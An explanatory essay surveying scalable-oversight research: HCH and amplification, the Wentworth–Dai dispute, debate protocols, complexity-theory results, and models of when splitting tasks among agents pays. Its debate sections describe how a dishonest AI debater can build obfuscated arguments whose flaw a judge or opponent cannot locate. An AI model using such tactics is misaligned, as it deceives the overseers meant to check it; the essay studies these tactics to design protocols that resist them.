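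Distillation adds another difficulty, since the fast model has to preserve the intentions of the people it imitates. Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as trustworthy as that person. But he thought that only an extremely powerful AI system could produce one, and that an approximate imitation might behave in ways that no test would reveal. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to transmit phone signals.

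Christiano also considered perfect imitation implausible. He relied on a stronger overseer, built by amplification, that would inspect a model's reasoning as well as its output, and on methods for finding situations in which the model would behave badly. Neither existed in finished form. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

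### Whether copies would repeat the failures of institutions

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published a deliberately one-sided attack on the approach. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and guessed that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen employees would already know how badly humans split up intellectual problems. An engineer agreed, saying that ten people on his teams could design a better product than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers would never have suggested. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project.

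Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, such as that done by production lines and competitive markets. But he objected that amplification needs far more, because someone has to split the main problem, then each of its subproblems, and so on. One subproblem that people cannot split may spoil the result, just as one error could when all twenty judgements had to be right.

This overstates the requirement in two ways. A different division may avoid the difficult subproblem, just as Parnas's second design avoided the shared data format. A practical system, unlike HCH, can also leave a hard piece whole and give it to a solver with more time. Less ambitious uses require even less. In a later discussion of AI agents, one commenter repeated Wentworth's objection that splitting a problem well is too difficult to treat as an afterthought. Another thought that tasks one worker can take over from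 another would be enough to speed up AI research considerably.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, questioned whether human institutions are good evidence about HCH. Economists have models that explain why large firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor, and why monopolies are wasteful. According to Dai, these models all assume that people have different interests, and most of the waste would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. Copies of one person have the same values, and HCH can use any number of them for free to coordinate the others. Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but thought Wentworth had not explained why it would fail despite these advantages.

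Wentworth replied that organisations also struggle with credit assignment, or working out how much each contribution helped or harmed the result. If a new medicine fails, the cause might be a bad theory, a contaminated sample or a mistake in the statistics. The team needs to know which, even if nobody is trying to avoid blame. He made a similar point about prices, which economists usually explain by conflicting interests. People can also learn from a price what a resource is worth elsewhere, which is useful even when everyone has the same goal.

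Another commenter supported this with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about walks and takeaway food. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted one another completely to report their risks, yet the price still saved them most of the negotiation. Dai agreed that prices can reduce negotiation in this way, and added that conflicting interests make matters worse, because people then misstate what things are worth to them and some beneficial trades never happen. He also thought that laborious calculations need not be a problem for a system with unlimited free labour.

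Wentworth's best evidence came from start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked. Nearly everyone there seemed to want the company to succeed, but they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. This shows that removing office politics isn't enough to make coordination easy, though it is one person's recollection and doesn't show how much of the trouble would have remained among identical copies. Wentworth added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and that faithful copies of people would do the same.

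He also described a way for HCH to go wrong without bad intentions. A worker far down the tree ignores the question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives a gripping but mistaken argument. The worker above finds it convincing and passes it on. In a huge tree this will happen many times, and the messages that reach the top will be the ones people are most inclined to repeat.

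A simple model shows when this becomes serious. Suppose that each worker asks k subquestions, that the tree has d levels below the top, and that each worker at the bottom produces such a message with probability p. Each worker above passes it on with probability q. There are kᵈ workers at the bottom, and a message has to get past d others to appear in the final answer, so the expected number that do is

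p × kᵈ × qᵈ = p(kq)ᵈ.

In a tree with six levels and ten subquestions per worker, one bad message per 10,000 workers at the bottom makes 100 bad messages in all. If every worker stops 95 per cent of the bad messages they receive, almost none will reach the top, and a deeper tree would let through even fewer. If every worker stops only half, one or two will reach the top, and each extra level will multiply that number by five. Adding levels increases the number that get through when q, the share each worker lets through, is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of subquestions per worker. The more subquestions each worker asks, the larger the share of bad messages each must stop to prevent this.

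Messages also differ in how persuasive they are. If 99 of the 100 get past each worker 20 per cent of the time and one gets past 90 per cent of the time, that one is more than 80 times as likely to reach the top as all the others put together. Whether this harms the final answer depends on how closely persuasiveness follows truth. If workers can check a claim, false messages will fail more often than true ones. One commenter therefore suggested giving every worker a laboratory, and Wentworth said access to experiments would make him much more optimistic. He also thought copies of himself might resist bad messages because they would be watching for them, but he distrusted this idea because most people probably believe the same of themselves.

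Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended amplification by pointing to an advantage over human organisations, which Wentworth accepted. An organisation has to teach an elaborate way of working to every employee, so the effort grows with the number of people. Developers who reuse one model have to teach it only once, so they can use much more elaborate procedures. Wentworth replied that if this is what makes HCH work, its supporters should say so prominently and test such procedures on people.

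Dai's reply refutes the direct inference from bureaucracies to HCH, because the two differ greatly, in HCH's favour. It doesn't answer Wentworth's more specific objections, because the problems of credit assignment and persuasive errors don't depend on selfishness.

### One long thought or many short ones

Wentworth had illustrated his view with a business owner who works on a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He expected an owner who was also an expert in law to write a much better contract than the two could together. Shah answered that an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. He said a year of study is impractical in ordinary life, but perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner, each working for a short time, could do as well. Wentworth asked why anyone should expect many people thinking briefly to equal one person thinking for a long time.

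A defender of the idea gave the example of buying a house. Suppose the buyer is considering 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and cares about 20 features such as safety and price. One person would have to make 120,000 checks. With enough copies, each copy can make one check, others can combine the 20 results for each neighbourhood, and a knockout tournament can reduce the 6,000 neighbourhoods to one in 13 rounds. Wentworth remarked that this simply assumes the problem can be split. The assumption is reasonable here as long as the buyer knows in advance which features matter. If seeing the first few places changes what the buyer wants, the instructions for the remaining checks are out of date.

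Christiano said that one could think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would. For Shah, it was enough that a large team of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert, whether or not the comparison was literally true.

Rafael Harth examined the question more formally in a series of essays between November 2020 and January 2021. He started with a set S of all the statements a particular person could consider, and a function d that gives each statement a positive number measuring how hard it is for that person to verify. An explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ that together imply s. The claim that they imply s is also on the list, so a critic can challenge it like any other statement.

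This lets Harth compare HCH with debate, a different scheme for supervising AI systems. In his idealised version of debate, one AI system gives an answer and an explanation. A second picks the statement that looks weakest, the first explains that statement, and so on until a human judge verifies a single remaining statement. The debaters know the best explanation from the start, while the people in HCH have to find one, so Harth describes debate as HCH plus an oracle that supplies the decomposition.

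An idea can be much easier to check than to find, as the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers illustrates. Its main step is to use any finite list of primes to construct a prime outside the list. For example, the list 2, 3, 5 gives 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31. Someone who hears this idea can check it quickly, but someone who has never seen the proof would probably not think to ask about it. In Harth's toy model, a worker can examine 100 possible explanations at random. If only one in a million is good, the worker has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, however easy it is to verify. This counts against Christiano's suggestion that a group able to evaluate arguments can also construct them.

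Harth then compared a person H, who has one hour at the top of an HCH tree, with a person D, who thinks alone for a hundred years. Both split problems into subproblems, but D can use each answer to choose a better question and repeat this millions of times, whereas H has time for only a few rounds. Harth called this the alternating problem.

He modelled it by letting y stand for a person's progress on a question, which is solved when y reaches the question's difficulty. Suppose first that each answer adds a fixed fraction of the difficulty. In that case every question would take about the same number of subquestions, which is absurd. One good hint can nearly solve a school exercise, but it makes almost no difference to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Harth found it more plausible that each answer adds a fraction c of the progress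 made so far, because people who understand more ask better questions. After n answers, progress is then

yₙ = y₀(1 + c)ⁿ.

If H gets 60 excellent answers in the hour and c is 0.1, progress grows about 300-fold. If D answers a million questions alone, and each is worth only a thousandth as much, progress grows by a factor of about 10⁴³. The model is crude, but it explains why HCH could have a ceiling. Workers can solve everything up to some difficulty with the help of those below them. Beyond that difficulty, an hour is too short to build the necessary understanding, even if every answer they receive is perfect.

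A worker whose hour is ending could get around this by writing notes and asking a fresh copy to continue. If the notes preserve a fraction r of the understanding, each hour multiplies progress by r(1 + c)ⁿ. With Harth's growth and 60 answers an hour, the chain would still advance if each handoff lost 99 per cent of the understanding. But r is unlikely to stay constant. As the material gets harder, a fresh copy may need the whole hour just to read the notes, which would stop progress.

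Harth called this loss the translation problem. A worker has to put everything it learns into words before another can use it. Some skills come only from practice on many examples and can't be passed on in a message. A worker may also leave out its most important discovery because it didn't seem relevant to the question. Another writer compared factored cognition to a colleague who delivers a report at a meeting and leaves. If someone then proposed an idea that had failed the week before, a colleague who stayed could warn them.

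Choosing the next subquestion has the same difficulty. A worker who is stuck could ask the others what to ask next, but they would need to know everything the worker has tried to give a useful reply. Including that whole history in the question conflicts with Ought's aim of keeping tasks "mostly independent". Harth suspected that finding the decomposition might be most of the work in solving a hard problem. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would not get people with no knowledge of the subject, working for at most 30 minutes each, to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the essays he would have said 50 to 60 per cent.

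Harth's conclusion that HCH would not be superintelligent excludes brute force, which would mean trying every possible decomposition. Shah saw no reason for the exclusion. If each worker asks two subquestions, a tree of the size that amplification aims to approximate has about 10³⁰ workers, and he didn't expect their methods to resemble those of an individual. That is a fair point about the idealised tree, but 10³⁰ workers who each tried one string of letters could cover only the strings of about 21 letters, so they would still need some idea of where to look. Harth's reason for the exclusion also applies to any real system. Nobody can run such a tree, and a trained model can reproduce its answers only if there is a way to compute them with far less computation.

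### What argument can settle

The dispute has continued since AI companies began to rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. A forum commenter took this as a sign that amplification doesn't work well on language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written. The commenter wondered whether the problem was the models, human reasoning, or the hope that any reasoner could be amplified without limit. The companies' choice is little evidence for any of these explanations, because checkable problems provide an easily obtained training signal and Christiano designed amplification for questions that lack one.

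Reasoning alone can refute claims that are too general. The Chinese Room bureaucracy shows that good intentions may not carry over from the workers to the whole, and Harth's prime-number example shows that checking a decomposition can be much easier than finding one. But only measurements in people or models can show how much understanding a page of notes preserves, or how often a careful reader will pass on a persuasive mistake.

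Measurements may not settle the dispute. Shah did not expect a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional techniques, because his hopes rested on vastly larger trees. Failure in a group of a hundred would therefore hardly count against his view. Wentworth objected that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any scheme by supposing it will behave differently at an untried size.

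## What has been proved about solving and checking problems in pieces

Proofs can apply to trees of any size, even ones too large to build, if the workers follow fixed rules. The proofs about amplification and similar schemes come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

Three classes of yes-or-no problems come up repeatedly. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a large Sudoku grid has a solution is in NP, because anyone can quickly check a completed grid. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however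 long it takes. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

### A tree that decides formulas

A typical problem in PSPACE is to decide whether a formula like this one is true:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y ≠ z).

Each variable is either true or false, ∃ means "there is", and ∀ means "for every". The formula means that for some value of x, whatever y is, z can then be chosen to make the rest of the formula true.

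A tree of workers can decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. A worker whose formula begins with a variable asks one copy of itself about the formula with that variable set to true, and another about the formula with it set to false. If the variable follows ∃, the worker answers yes when at least one copy does. If it follows ∀, the worker answers yes only when both do. A worker with no variables left evaluates its formula.

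If x is true, the first condition always holds, and setting z to the opposite of y satisfies the second, so this branch returns yes. If x is false, the branch fails when y is also false. The top worker needs only one yes, so the formula is true. The tree needs 15 workers.

With 100 variables, the tree needs 2¹⁰¹ − 1 workers, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Each does a little clerical work, but together they can decide formulas that no known method would let a single worker decide in a reasonable time. An algorithm can quickly rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a formula of this kind, so the same rule covers the whole class. But splitting the problem doesn't reduce the total work. One worker could go through the branches in turn, keeping notes on only 100 settings at a time, and would take about as many steps as the tree has workers.

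### What the HCH proofs assume

In two posts in 2020, Hubinger worked out which complexity classes HCH could reach. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes a perfectly trained model and a person who can carry out any polynomial-time procedure and consult the model while training it. A class is within reach if, for every problem in it, the person has a strategy that makes the model answer correctly.

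His proof that weak HCH reaches PSPACE has a line of workers run a program one step at a time. Each worker receives the full contents of the computer's memory in a message, performs one step, and sends the updated contents to the next worker. When the program finishes, the workers pass the answer back up the line. Each worker asks only one subquestion, so the problem is never split into separate parts.

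Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* extended the result to EXP, the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The algorithm's memory may now be too large to fit in a message, so workers ask what one place in it contained at one step. The recipient of such a question asks a few similar ones about the step before. The questions stay short because even step number 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write. Strong HCH, whose messages can include pointers, reaches every yes-or-no problem that a computer can decide.

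These results settle little of the dispute over amplification. The workers in the proofs run a program by hand, which is the mechanical computation that Yudkowsky excluded, and somebody must already have the program. One commenter also objected that nobody can build the perfect model that the safety arguments are about if physical machines can't solve problems outside P. Another replied that complexity classes are only an analogy, because they describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a tiny instance of a hard NP problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

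### Debate follows a single branch

The analogy came from debate, the scheme that Harth compared with HCH. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems, Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. If only Alice speaks, a polynomial-time judge can settle problems in NP, because she can supply the proof. If Bob may reply, Alice wins when there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with her. Each further turn adds an ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

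The tree of workers had to try both values of every variable. In a debate, Alice chooses the value of each ∃ variable and Bob chooses the value of each ∀ variable, so the judge sees only one branch. If both play perfectly, the outcome of that branch is the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrated this by counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024, of which 97 are below 512. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. The judge asks her for the count in each half. If her two figures add up to 173, at least one must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check sums and test whether that one number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round.

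*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that the judge needs to read very little. Alice writes out every step of the judge's calculation, and Bob points to one step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed value and the two values it depends on, which is about log₂ m + 3 bits for a calculation of m steps. The paper's figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits is optimistic, since the judge must read at least 20 bits for any problem that depends on the whole input. If the judge's calculation took the cube of the input's length, or 10¹⁸ steps, the same method would still need only about 63 bits.

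All this assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Bob must always know which half of Alice's claim is false, however hard that is to work out.

### When each solver sees half the data

In debate, the judge can do little work partly because both debaters see all the data. If each solver sees only part of the data, the solvers may have to send each other nearly all of it.

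Suppose two librarians want to know whether their libraries own any title in common. Each knows only their own library's holdings, which come from a catalogue of n titles. They must exchange at least n bits in the worst case, however they arrange their messages.

The proof uses the cases where one library owns exactly the titles that the other lacks. There are 2ⁿ of them, one for each collection the first library could own, and the correct answer is always "no overlap". Suppose that two of these cases, one where the first library owns S and another where it owns T, lead to the same exchange of messages. Each librarian's messages depend only on their own holdings and what they have heard so far, so the exchange would also be the same if the first library owned S and the second owned everything except T, or if the first owned T and the second everything except S. The librarians would therefore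 answer "no overlap" in both of these mixed cases. But some title belongs to only one of S and T, and in one of the mixed cases both libraries own it, so that answer would be wrong. Each of the 2ⁿ original cases therefore needs its own exchange, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ exchanges shorter than n bits.

Letting the librarians toss coins and make occasional errors reduces the communication they need by only a constant factor. This seriously limits handoffs by summary. A page of 3,000 characters holds at most about 24,000 bits, which is generally too few to determine whether two lists from a catalogue of a million titles overlap. Two AI agents that each read half of an archive have the same problem if they need to know whether anything in one half contradicts anything in the other.

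How much the librarians must communicate depends on the question, though. They can check whether they own exactly the same titles by comparing short random fingerprints of their lists, and will almost certainly get the right answer. A large overlap is also easy to detect, because titles sampled at random from one library will soon include a shared one.

Checking takes much less communication if the debaters have seen both lists. If Alice falsely says that there is no overlap, Bob can name a shared title, which takes 20 bits for a catalogue of a million, and the judge looks it up in both libraries. If Alice is right, any title Bob names will be missing from at least one library.

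### When each step needs the one before

Some problems are hard to divide even if every worker sees all the data. A logic circuit is a list of gates, each of which combines two earlier values into a new one. One worker can find the circuit's output by going down the list, but extra workers don't help where each gate needs the output of the one before it.

A cleverer method might avoid the wait, but few researchers expect to find one that works for every circuit. Evaluating circuits is P-complete, which means that an algorithm can easily translate any other problem in P into it. If a polynomial number of workers could evaluate every circuit in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of its size, every problem in P would have an equally fast parallel solution. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P have no such solution, though they haven't proved it.

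HCH avoids this limit only because it is enormous. To find out whether a program gets from state A to state B in a million steps, a worker can ask, for every possible halfway state M, whether A leads to M in half a million steps and whether M leads to B in the other half million. Repeated halving reaches single steps after 20 levels. But a program with just 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 possible values of M at each level, and every extra bit doubles that number.

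In a debate nobody has to guess M, because Alice can run the program and state it. Bob also runs the program and points to the half that is wrong, and after 20 rounds the judge checks one step. So a process that can't be divided among people carrying it out may still divide well for someone checking it. Irving and colleagues noted that this fails when the process includes chance. Alice could describe a simulated coin that lands heads 100 times in a row, which is extremely unlikely even though no single toss looks wrong.

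### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, researchers testing debate with people found a much more general version of this difficulty. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) calls it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the error is.

Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking contest. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of such numbers. A dishonest Alice can still argue that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one claim is false, because only the smaller of the two prime factors is below the square root. Bob knows that the argument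 fails but can't tell which claim is false. If he challenges one at random, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it is true and Alice wins.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is right.

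Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest argument about the quick test looks so different from the list of ranges. They were more worried about ordinary arguments, such as those about physics problems with icebergs and balls on strings. The dishonest debater can construct such an argument by repeatedly adding a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater will usually have several false claims to build on, and each one sounds like something an honest expert might say.

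An honest expert can't always answer with a short argument, because explaining years of experience to a layperson can take a huge tree of claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, a class far below PSPACE that is roughly NP with a checker who may toss coins. They expected the same problem to limit amplification, where a worker who relies on a thousand answers has no better way to find the bad one.

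### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes one way to prevent obfuscation. Alice must write out a complete argument that a person could judge step by step. Bob goes through it and points to an error, so the judge needs to check only that place. The honest side can always win these debates with a limited amount of computation.

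Alice can't use her thousand ranges here unless she writes out every trial division in each one, and there are far too many divisions for that. But honest debaters can't leave anything out either. A programmer defending a software change, for example, would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This approach suits a calculation that Alice has already performed, but it gives up most of what made debate attractive.

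*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes Bob for some problems, so the judge questions a single AI system. The guarantee holds if the calculation still gives the right result when a small fraction of its human judgements are wrong, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgement is unlikely to have such a pattern, so the guarantee probably applies only to calculations that can tolerate a few errors.

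### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Prover-estimator debate also requires arguments that survive a few errors. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gains only if she named the right direction.

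Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a number like RSA-2048 into ten ranges. Bob can say that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, but that there is no chance that all ten are empty. If Alice picks a range that is empty, Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he can lower the chance of a factor in each part to 1 per cent, and his next estimate is off by only one point. Alice would need to find the factor to prove him badly wrong.

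Bob could use the same tactic against honest arguments by doubting everything a little. An honest Alice therefore needs a decomposition that is stable. Let ε be the largest probability that any one sub-answer is wrong. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, however the errors are related to one another,

probability that the combined answer changes ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose the claim is that a majority of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If a random 17 are wrong, each of the 66 has a 26 per cent chance of being among them, and the claim is certain to be overturned, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, one error is enough. Each of the 50 then has a 2 per cent chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 50. A claim that depends on n subclaims all being true has ρ = n.

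Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can earn at least a certain level of reward if she has a stable decomposition and can answer all its subquestions. They also proved that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below that level with only moderately more computation than she uses. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol rejects an unstable argument whether it is true or false.

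The proof has its own weaknesses. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee covers the average question, not each one. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims but more than ten billion for ten, so handling all 99 studies in a single round would be infeasible. An earlier version's main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake.

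### The limit on stable decompositions

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), everyone agrees beforehand on how the answers combine, and Alice states which subclaims are true. If Bob shows that the decomposition is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the way the answers combine.

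If Alice falsely claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of those 66. Bob picks one of the 66 and, without knowing anything about medicine, has about a one in four chance of picking a misdescribed one. With d levels of such claims, his chance of ending at a false statement is at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64, so 300 repetitions would catch Alice about 99 per cent of the time. The full tree has 99³ endpoints, or nearly a million. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

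Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. Finding a flaw then takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. Suppose a proof is correct only if both halves are, and each half divides in the same way for 20 levels. Here ρ is 2 and d is 20, so ρᵈ is 2²⁰, the number of individual steps. A debater who can't recognise the bad step has no general method that is better than checking most of the proof.

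A better protocol would have to use something this model leaves out. One possibility is the structure of the checking procedure. In classical results, a checker gains enormous power because the procedure is a known program with algebraic structure, but nobody can read a person's judgement as code. Bob might instead exploit the limits of Alice's abilities. Li and colleagues left both possibilities open.

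Other work from 2026 examines assumptions behind these theorems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) focuses on learning, because a proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who carries out checks incorrectly, but its guarantees require knowing, for each application, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs it wrongly. For most kinds of expert work, nobody has good estimates of either rate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debate can mislead the judge through the choice of what else to convey, even when the verdict is right and the statements are accurate.

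### Which tasks fit the theorems

Board games and computer programs with fixed inputs come closest to the original assumptions, because their rules settle every disputed step. Formal mathematical proofs fit the debates that require a complete written argument. But these cases, where the theorems apply best, are also where people need them least, because a program can check every line of a formal proof without any debate.

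Reviews of scientific evidence fit the stable protocols when many studies support the same conclusion and a judge can assess each one. The proofs assume that the judge assesses each study correctly, so if all the studies share a flaw that the judge doesn't recognise, the debate will return the wrong answer. Legal questions can also fit. A criminal charge with five elements has a ρ of 5 because the prosecution must prove all of them, but a court can examine all five.

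Security reviews are a poor fit because a program is secure only if none of its thousands of parts has an exploitable error, which puts ρ in the thousands. Overlapping tests can help show that software usually works, since several would have to be misleading at once for that conclusion to be wrong, but an attacker needs only one exploitable error that they all miss.

A single research project can contain both kinds of claim, as in Li and colleagues' example of an AI agent that writes a paper in quantitative social science. The agent's claim that most of the literature supports a statistical assumption may be stable, but its claim that no mistake in the code changes the result depends on every line that affects that result. In either case, the theorems assume an agent that can already produce a suitable decomposition and answer its subquestions, so they leave open Harth's suspicion that finding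 the decomposition is most of the work.

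## Mathematical models of when splitting a task pays

Even when a team could solve a problem, one solver may be the better choice, because dividing the work has costs of its own. The simplest model of this deals only with speed. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors shorten only the part of a job that they can share. If n workers share a fraction p of the job equally and one worker has to do the rest, the speed-up is

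1 / (1 − p + p/n).

Ten workers who share 90 per cent of a job therefore finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3 times as fast as one worker, and a thousand would finish it 9.9 times as fast. The speed-up can't exceed 10 however many workers there are, because the remaining tenth of the job still takes the same amount of time.

Amdahl's law ignores the time spent on coordination. If a tenth of the task cannot be split, and each member of the team adds 1 per cent of the original time in meetings and merging, a team of n needs 0.1 + 0.9/n + 0.01n of the time that one worker needs alone. A team of nine or ten is fastest, at 3.4 times the speed of one worker, and a team of 90 is slightly slower than a single worker.

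The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy based a theory of specialisation on a similar trade-off in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). Adam Smith had held that the size of the market limits how far people divide their work. Becker and Murphy argued that coordination costs often stop them sooner. In their model, members of a larger team each cover a narrower range of tasks and become better at them. The benefit per worker therefore rises with team size, but so does the cost of coordination. The best size is where one more member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

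Suppose, for illustration, that each worker in a team of n produces 10√n − n, where the second term is the coordination cost. A worker alone produces 9, each member of a team of 25 produces 25, which is the maximum, and each member of a team of 100 produces nothing. Halving the coordination cost raises the best team size from 25 to 100. Becker and Murphy assumed that knowledge makes specialists more productive. If more knowledge raises the first term to 12√n, the best size becomes 36. In their model, some coordination costs come from conflicting interests and others from failures of communication. Copies of one AI model might avoid the conflicts, as Dai argued about HCH, but they would still have to communicate.

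*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proved a link between communication and speed for AI agents built on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. If the communication a team needs for a task doesn't grow with the length of the input, neither does the number of sequential steps one agent needs. On other tasks, adding agents can reduce the number of sequential steps but requires more communication. On the hardest tasks, agents communicate a great deal and save no steps, although together they can handle more text than one agent could.

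### A proof that one agent cannot lose

Speed is often less important than whether the answer is right. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a short argument that a team which passes summaries can't be more accurate than one agent with the same information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in view, and M the messages that the team's members write from C. Since M contains nothing about Y that wasn't already in C,

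I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. It follows that the lowest possible error rate from C is at most the lowest possible from M. Whatever the team does with its messages, the single agent could write the same messages for itself and apply the same rule to them.

Suppose two men and two women are equally likely to be guilty of a crime, and a police file identifies the culprit. A detective who reads the file can always name the culprit, but a colleague who receives only the summary "it was a woman" will be right half the time.

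Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, reached a similar conclusion about decisions. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe the theorem as showing that any network of agents that receives no new information from outside can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with access to everything the network knows.

Both results compare ideal readers, which extract everything their context contains. The text of a mathematics problem determines its answer, so by this measure it leaves no uncertainty, yet a model may still fail to find the answer. Tran and Kiela present their result as a comparison at equal budgets, but the inequality contains no budget term. It assumes only that the single agent is an ideal reader.

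They tested what happens when that assumption fails, using questions that require four linked facts and a reasoning budget of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They replaced randomly chosen tokens in the context with a mask symbol. A single agent did better than a chain of agents when 30 per cent of the tokens were masked, but worse when 70 per cent were. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent did better throughout. *PACE* (2026) adds that teams can also avoid the bound when a task needs separate contexts or tools that run in parallel.

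How much a summary loses depends on what it contains as well as its length. In a later version of their work, Ao and colleagues let a coordinator go back to the original records, and they prove how many checks it still needs after receiving different reports. Suppose two providers each have one free appointment slot, numbered from 00 to 99, and the coordinator has to find out whether it is the same slot. Each provider's agent may report only one digit. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten yes-or-no checks. If one agent reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot fits both reports, and two checks are enough. The reports are equally short and accurate in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from the choice of which digit each agent reports.

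### A proof that the team's lead keeps growing

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They describe a task by its depth, the number of steps it takes in sequence, and its width, the range of abilities it calls for. In Anchan and Sen's account of the proof, a single agent succeeds at each step with probability σ, so it completes a task of depth d with probability σᵈ. The team has N agents that attempt every step independently. If at least one of them is right, a selector picks the right answer with probability r. The team's chance of completing the task is then

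[r(1 − (1 − σ)ᴺ)]ᵈ.

Suppose σ = 0.9, N = 3 and r = 0.99. The team then completes each step with probability 0.989. Over ten steps, the team succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the single agent 35 per cent. Over 100 steps, the team succeeds 33 per cent of the time, more than 12,000 times as often as the single agent. The ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's grows without limit as the task gets longer.

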